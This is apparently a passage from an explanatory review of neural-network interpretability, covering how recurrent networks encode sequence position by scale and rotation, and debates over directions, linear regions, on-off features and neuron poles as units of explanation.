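The code is therefore a counterexample to any account in which on-off token directions carry everything. Whether it also contradicts the idea that features are directions depends on the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a network stores linearly from features that can be read linearly. A layered state stores its features linearly, because it is a sum of vectors, but they can't be read linearly.

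The signs of the state's own units wouldn't preserve the sequence either. If token directions are random, the angle formula for random layers applies. Adding a second token at a scale of 0.1 turns the state by 5.7 degrees, which changes the signs of about two units out of 64. Replacing the third token, at a scale of 0.01, changes no signs about three times out of four. The first token could be identified from the signs, but they would contain little information about the rest. Scales that shrink more slowly would leave more information in the signs, though Csordás and colleagues didn't test this on their networks.

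### Is it only the scale?

The layered edit succeeds 94% of the time even at 1,024 units, where the network has a separate subspace for each position. Success with this edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses scale alone. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate gates that close at different times, because it has a separate scale for every unit and can let some units fade faster than others.

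The same freedom allows a token's direction to change. Suppose a token enters two units as (1, 1), and the first unit's scale shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per position and the second's by 0.5. Three positions later, the same token enters as (0.73, 0.125), which is much weaker and points about 35 degrees away from the original direction. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 as a control, accuracy fell to 21%. The scale could still change with position, but only linearly and with the same slope in every unit. The control shows that the shape of the scaling matters, but it doesn't show that directions stay fixed.

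Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) later measured both the size and the direction of the change that each speech sound (phoneme) causes in a recurrent network's state, in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. Their network repeats English words given as sequences of phonemes. It is an LSTM, which is related to the GRU but has two state vectors, here of 128 units each. The size of the change fell with the phoneme's position, as the onion hypothesis predicts, whereas in untrained networks it stayed flat. But the direction for a given phoneme also turned with position, until it was nearly at right angles to its initial direction.

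They therefore proposed a spiral, in which the scale shrinks and the direction rotates. The table shows the percentage of one-phoneme edits that produced exactly the intended word.

| Edit | Result is an invented word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping position subspaces | 0 | 10 |
| Swapping pair subspaces | 17 | 23 |
| Onion | 63 | 90 |
| Spiral | 72 | 93 |

The rotation helps mainly from the fourth position onwards, where shrinking scales have squeezed the positions close together. When both the original and the edited word were real, the two edits did equally well, at over 99%. So scale is a large part of this network's code for position, though not all of it. The study covers one network of one size. (Momeni and colleagues also found that responses in human auditory cortex change less from one phoneme to the next later in a word, but this correlation doesn't show that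 the brain reads position from it.)

### Capacity, feedback and noise

Csordás and colleagues explain the layered code by the network having too few dimensions to give every token at every position its own direction. That would require 270 directions in 64 dimensions, while the layered code needs only 30 directions.

A control experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output while answering. These networks also solved the task, but they stored the sequence differently. Swapping pair subspaces worked 95% of the time, the layered edit worked 41% of the time, and a linear probe could read the whole sequence 89% of the time. So a 64-unit network can store the sequence in a code that is mostly readable by direction. The layered code appears when the network is small and receiving its own output makes it easy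 to remove one token at a time. Many text generators also receive their own output, but few have to repeat a random list from a single small vector.

The layered code suits reading a list from one end to the other, but Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the fifth token, for example, is hard to reach without first removing the four before it.

Small errors can also damage it. In the three-token example, subtracting 0.98 instead of 1 leaves 0.02 of "b" in the state. The network still outputs "c" next, but then "b" again instead of "a". With nine tokens and a factor of 0.4, the last scale is about 0.0007, so leaving even 0.001 of the first token in the state could hide the ninth. The trained networks still worked with 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. Csordás and colleagues think several units may store the same information, so that their errors partly cancel.

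### Transformers and state-space models

Csordás and colleagues thought similar codes could arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but they tested only GRUs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still lists the onion code only for the GRU. The non-linear codes it lists for transformers are mostly circles and spirals, such as a circle for the days of the week.

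A transformer has less need for an onion code, because attention can access every earlier token. McCoy and colleagues removed that advantage by making a small transformer pass the whole list through one vector. Combining each letter with its position again reproduced the vector well, with at least 97% of outputs correct on average for each task. But that description includes the onion code as a special case, in which the vectors for different positions are parallel and differ only in length, so a good fit doesn't show whether the transformer used scale or direction. Normalisation doesn't rule out scale, since dividing the whole vector by one number leaves the ratios between the onion's layers unchanged.

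Transformers also show signs of storing information in the scale of their activations. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) analyses models given no explicit position information. With small random weights, attention is almost an even average over the tokens so far. An average of $m$ independent values has a variance proportional to $1/m$, so the spread of the output indicates the current position, but not which token came where. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) instead attributes position information in such models to the similarity of nearby embeddings. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that the length of a transformer's activation vector reflects depth in a sentence's grammatical tree, but only as a working hypothesis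 for models with one type of normalisation.

There is less evidence about state-space models. Many of them multiply each unit of the state by its own decay factor at every step. Older tokens would then shrink and change direction, as in the two-unit example, so a mixture of scale and rotation seems more likely than a pure onion representation.

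## Neurons, directions, regions and on-off features as units of interpretation

Explaining a network requires choosing units of interpretation, and the main candidates involve different assumptions about activation strength. If a feature is a direction, its strength is part of what it represents, whereas variation in strength is noise if features are either present or absent. On a third view, strength matters when it moves the activations from one linear region into another. Single neurons, the oldest candidate, returned in late 2026 in a form that treats the sign of a neuron's activation as part of the unit.

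### Directions and intensity

Most work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in a layer's activations. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a 2024 statement of it by Chris Olah of Anthropic. A model represents several features at once by adding their vectors, and the length of each vector gives the feature's intensity "or perhaps the model's confidence in its presence". In symbols,

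$$x = b + \sum_i s_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $s_i$ its strength. A later component that takes a weighted sum of $x$ with weights $r$ receives $s_i\,(r \cdot d_i)$ from feature $i$, so doubling the strength doubles the effect, whatever else is present.

Intensity and confidence are different quantities. One review may be clearly but mildly negative, while another could be either furious or sarcastic. The hypothesis allows both readings of $s_i$, so researchers have to find out which applies to a given feature. A footnote to Olah's statement also allows for binary features, which are only ever 0 or 1, such as ones that mark a memorised training example.

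The hypothesis allows a feature to have more than one dimension. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats additive behaviour as more fundamental than having one dimension, because researchers could adapt interpretability methods to multidimensional features with little change, but not to representations that don't add and scale. They could adapt them to the curve for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example.

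Hewitt tested scaling directly in ordinary language models, using steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a vector that steers for a different task at each of four lengths, such as writing with negative sentiment at one of them. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

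The experiment shows that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. Because the vector was optimised to have this property, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens to the model's own features over their normal range of strengths. One objection is that gradient descent can find strange vectors that the model never produces. Hewitt answers that optimised vectors steer better than directions from SAEs or from differences between averages, and that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes them.

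### Regions as the place where a direction is valid

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions keep their meaning only over a limited range. In a network without biases or nonlinearities, doubling one layer's activations doubles every class score without changing their ranking. In a ReLU network, the same doubling can switch later units on or off. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the classifier's prediction changed to cheetah.

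Part of the reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. A unit's threshold blocks interference from an overlapping feature only when that feature is weak. Suppose a unit detects feature A with a bias of −0.3, and feature B overlaps with A's direction by 0.2. At a strength of 1, B contributes 0.2, so the unit stays off. At a strength of 3, B contributes 0.6 and the unit outputs 0.3, as if A were weakly present.

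Black and colleagues therefore propose groups of neighbouring linear regions, which are polytopes (flat-sided shapes), as units. They divide one layer's activation space by the on-off pattern of all the units from that layer to a later one. Regions that share a boundary differ in a single gate, so they usually apply similar affine maps, and inputs that the network treats alike should fall in nearby regions. This is compatible with the direction view within one region, but the same direction may mean different things in distant regions.

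### Three predictions and their tests

On this view, a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several regions or groups of regions, each with one meaning. Black and colleagues clustered activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, and most of the clusters had a single theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering by on-off patterns alone, without the strengths, also gave clusters with a clear theme. Black and colleagues explain that the pattern still constrains the strengths, because each gate shows which side of a hyperplane the activation lies on.

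This supports the claim about regions less than it seems to because, as Black and colleagues argue, any small enough neighbourhood in a smooth network should have one meaning, with or without linear regions. A stronger version of the prediction did badly, because the 64 directions they found in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, using a standard factorisation method, had largely consistent meanings across regions.

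The next prediction is that boundaries between regions cluster where meanings change. For activations $a$ and $b$ from two images, Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries as

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{\text{number of gates that differ}}{\lVert a - b \rVert}.$$

Dividing by distance is necessary because images of different classes lie further apart, so a path between them would cross more boundaries anyway. In trained InceptionV1, boundary density was slightly higher between classes than within them, and the gap grew towards the output. An untrained network had no such gap.

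The untrained network is a control that many pattern experiments lack, but the measure itself may still produce some of the gap. In a wide layer with evenly spread boundaries, the number of differing gates is proportional to the angle between two activations, while $\lVert a - b \rVert$ is the straight-line distance. For vectors of equal length, the ratio of differing gates to distance is about 6% higher at 90 degrees than at 60. Training pulls classes apart, so it could raise the measured density between classes without moving any boundaries towards them. Comparing pairs at the same distance would remove this effect.

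If regions determine where a direction is valid, a classifier should change its answer when scaling moves an activation across many region boundaries. Black and colleagues scaled the activations of a middle layer and found boundaries densely packed about halfway between the original activation and zero. When they scaled activations beyond their original size, boundaries became sparser, but the predicted class still changed. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

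The outer limit needn't come from a region boundary, because each region applies an affine map, which includes a constant. Suppose that scaling an activation by $t$ gives one class a score of $2t + 3$ and another a score of $3t + 1$. At $t = 1$ the first class scores higher, 5 to 4, and at $t = 3$ the second does, 10 to 9, although no gate has changed. So scaling a direction can change the predicted class even inside one region, and an explanation by regions still has to include activation strengths.

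### Too many regions, and boundaries that do little

The layer of InceptionV1 used in some of these experiments has 40,768 dimensions. Black and colleagues say it has too many boundaries for a map to show differences in density. In networks of this size, nearly every input has its own on-off pattern, so the useful unit has to be a group of regions.

Grouping on-off patterns requires a measure of their similarity. Hamming distance counts every gate equally, but Gamba and colleagues found that the number of boundaries on a path is a poor guide to how nonlinear the function is along it. Weighting each gate by its effect would help, but that effect includes the unit's strength and the slope of everything after it, so the grouping would no longer depend on the on-off pattern alone.

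Groups of regions also don't break down into separate properties. A text can be negative, in French and about football at the same time. With 20 independent yes-or-no properties like these, there are 20 directions to describe but over a million combinations, each of which could be its own group. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to get from regions to features that can be understood separately, and that they aren't sure the gain in accuracy makes up for this.

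### Plateaus in language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions by their effect instead of their gates. They took the residual-stream activations $a$ and $b$ of two prompts at an early layer, replaced the activation with

$$(1 - t)\,a + t\,b$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1, and ran the rest of the model. The output often stayed nearly constant, changed sharply over a narrow range of $t$, then stayed nearly constant again. These stable regions seem to be much larger than linear regions, so a path can cross a great many gates inside one without much effect. They became more distinct with training and in larger models. Prompts with similar meanings tended to lie in the same region and to lead to similar predictions.

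The plateaus suggest that later layers suppress small deviations and respond mainly to which region the activation is in, which is closer to on-off behaviour. If each feature's effect were proportional to its strength, the output should change steadily along the path. But a path between two unrelated prompts mixes all of their features, so it can't show that any single feature is binary. The output also depends on Haiku's line count, which is a graded quantity, and a model could have both graded quantities and on-off behaviour.

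*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) ran a related test, building artificial activations by adding up SAE latents. The plateaus around them were weaker than those around real activations, even when the artificial activations matched real ones in the number of active latents and the angles between them. A list of latents and their strengths therefore seems to omit some of what makes the model stable.

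### How on-off features can share units

There is a theoretical reason to expect such suppression. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies features that are exactly 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. The basic task is to compute, for every pair of features, whether both equal 1. With 1,000 features, giving each pair its own unit would take 499,500 units.

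Instead, each unit connects to a random subset $S$ of the features and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in S} x_k - 1\Big).$$

One can tell whether features $i$ and $j$ are both present by averaging the units connected to both. For example, if each of 10,000 units connects to any given feature with probability 0.1, about 100 units connect to both $i$ and $j$.

| Features present | What the 100 units output | Average |
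|---|---|---|
| $i$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 1 | 1 |
| $i$ and an unrelated feature $k$ | 1 for the 10 or so also connected to $k$, otherwise 0 | about 0.1 |
| $i$, $j$ and $k$ | 2 for those 10, otherwise 1 | about 1.1 |

The average is near 1 when both features are present and near 0 otherwise, so 10,000 units can replace half a million. No single unit has a specific meaning, because each is used for thousands of pairs. Hänni and colleagues prove that about $m^{2/3}$ units are enough for $m$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the input features share dimensions.

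The errors of 0.1 do no harm if one stops here. But suppose that a unit in the next layer adds up 100 such features, each with an error of 0.1. If the errors have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, the same as one real feature. If they all have the same sign, it is 10. After a few layers the errors would overwhelm the signal, so the network has to remove them along the way. The function

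$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5)$$

does this for one value, turning anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1. Since there are more features than units, a network can't give each feature its own pair of units for the purpose. Hänni and colleagues construct correction layers that clean up many features while sharing units. With these, a network $d$ units wide can run a Boolean circuit about $d^{1.5}$ features wide for a great many steps. For $d = 1{,}000$, that is roughly 32,000 features, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

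The correction works only because every correct value is 0 or 1. It would erase the difference between a sentiment of 0.8 and one of 1.0, because it would treat that difference as an error. A network could represent a graded quantity with several on-off features, but this would take more units, as described for the counting models. The theory therefore offers a reason why networks with crowded layers might use binary features rather than graded ones. Whether trained networks use anything like this construction is an open question, but if they do, they should have stable regions.

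Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where many features have to fit into few dimensions, but not among MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If that is right, single neurons may be more meaningful than the theory of superposition implies.

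### Neurons with two signs

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for neurons as units of interpretation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay revisits the best-known example of a neuron that seemed to mix unrelated concepts, an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

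The essay's main estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The reason for counting the signs separately lies in the gated MLPs of most recent language models, whose neurons compute

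$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

from two sets of weights, $g$ and $u$. The first factor works as a soft gate, close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is very negative. The second can have either sign. With $g \cdot x = 3$, the first factor is 2.86, so $u \cdot x = 2$ gives an activation of 5.7 and $u \cdot x = -2$ gives −5.7. A plain SiLU unit never outputs less than −0.28, so its negative activations are always weak.

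The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. At 5.7 it adds a long vector along $w$, and at −5.7 it adds an equally long vector in the opposite direction, usually in response to quite different text. An on-off description would count the neuron as active in both cases and so merge two opposite effects. Pooling both signs would make the neuron look polysemantic even if each sign had a single meaning.

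*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so it promotes "John" by adding $-w$. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, but looking at what the neuron adds shows what the two contexts have in common.

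Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, which makes it a special case of the direction view. The model's weights fix the direction, so nobody has to train an SAE to find it, but the strength and sign still vary with the input.

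### Strong and weak firings of a neuron

Cammarata's percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations raises the share of non-arbitrary neurons to about 97% in small samples. In the binary coding study, by contrast, the Python latent's weak activations showed no theme. If weak activations mark text loosely related to a concept, then activation strength measures how closely the text matches the concept, and applying a threshold discards that information.

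How much the model uses this information is a separate question. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

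This supports treating weak activations as nearly off, but it doesn't show that strong ones can be treated as simply on, because the surviving neurons kept their exact strengths. Tigges and colleagues came closer to testing whether those strengths matter. They had a language model predict each neuron's activations from a written description, and the simulated strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. A useful further test would be to replace each strong activation with the average for its pole and measure how much of the damage returns.

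inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other dense families, meaning those without separate experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. A fixed percentage is a stricter limit for large models, whose loss is lower to begin with, so it may exaggerate the rise. Even so, explaining one prediction neuron by neuron would involve a very long list of signed strengths.

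The same study found that the neurons in experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, including an expert that is always active raises the share of neurons needed under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

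Other work fits the case for neurons better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do. But in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. *Media Monitor* quotes two sceptical responses to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton could be right even if the 90% figure holds up, because a neuron can have one clear function without anyone knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine.

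testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts researchers test on, since the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. This bears on strength too. An activation that is weak, and apparently negligible, on ordinary text may be strong on text that nobody has tried.

### A sentiment feature at two strengths

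Suppose a feature for negative sentiment has a strength of 0.5 on "The food was fine but slow to arrive" and 6 on "This was the worst meal of my life". We need different evidence for each candidate unit to show that it fully explains these numbers.

| Unit | Account of 0.5 and 6 | What a complete explanation must add |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The same feature, twelve times as strong | Whether strength tracks intensity or confidence, and the range in which its effect stays proportional |
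| Group of linear regions | The same meaning only if both reviews fall in one group | A rule for grouping regions, and how strength affects the output within each group |
| On-off feature | Both present, or only the second if the threshold is above 0.5 | Evidence that strengths on the same side of the threshold are interchangeable |
| Neuron pole | A short and a long step along one signed vector | The contributions of all the other neurons that affect sentiment |

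The on-off account needs to pass a swap test like the one in causal scrubbing. If the feature counts as on above a threshold of 0.3, changing its strength on the first review to 6 should not affect what the model does next. If the model then describes the slow service as a disaster, "negative sentiment is present" was an incomplete explanation. Splitting the feature into "mildly negative" and "very negative" could rescue the explanation, but this brings back some of the information about strength as extra on-off features.

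The neuron account, unlike the others, is complicated by the possibility that praise drives the same neuron to −6. That neuron would then cover the whole scale from delight to disgust, with indifference near zero, and removing its negative activations would damage the model's response to praise while leaving its response to complaints intact. But other neurons could write positive sentiment separately, and a mild complaint might come from many weak contributions instead of one of strength 0.5.

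An experiment could distinguish several of these accounts by setting the feature to 0.5, 2, 4 and 6 in the same review, leaving everything else unchanged, and recording how far the model's log-odds shift towards a negative next word. A steady rise, such as 0.25, 1, 2 and 3, would support the direction view. Shifts of 0, 0, 3 and 3 would suggest a switch between 2 and 4. If the output changed to an unrelated subject at 6, as it might with one of Hewitt's vectors, the direction would be valid only over a limited range. The strengths should stay within the range that real reviews produce. The experiment would also need many reviews, each examined separately, because switches at different strengths in different reviews would average out to a smooth rise.
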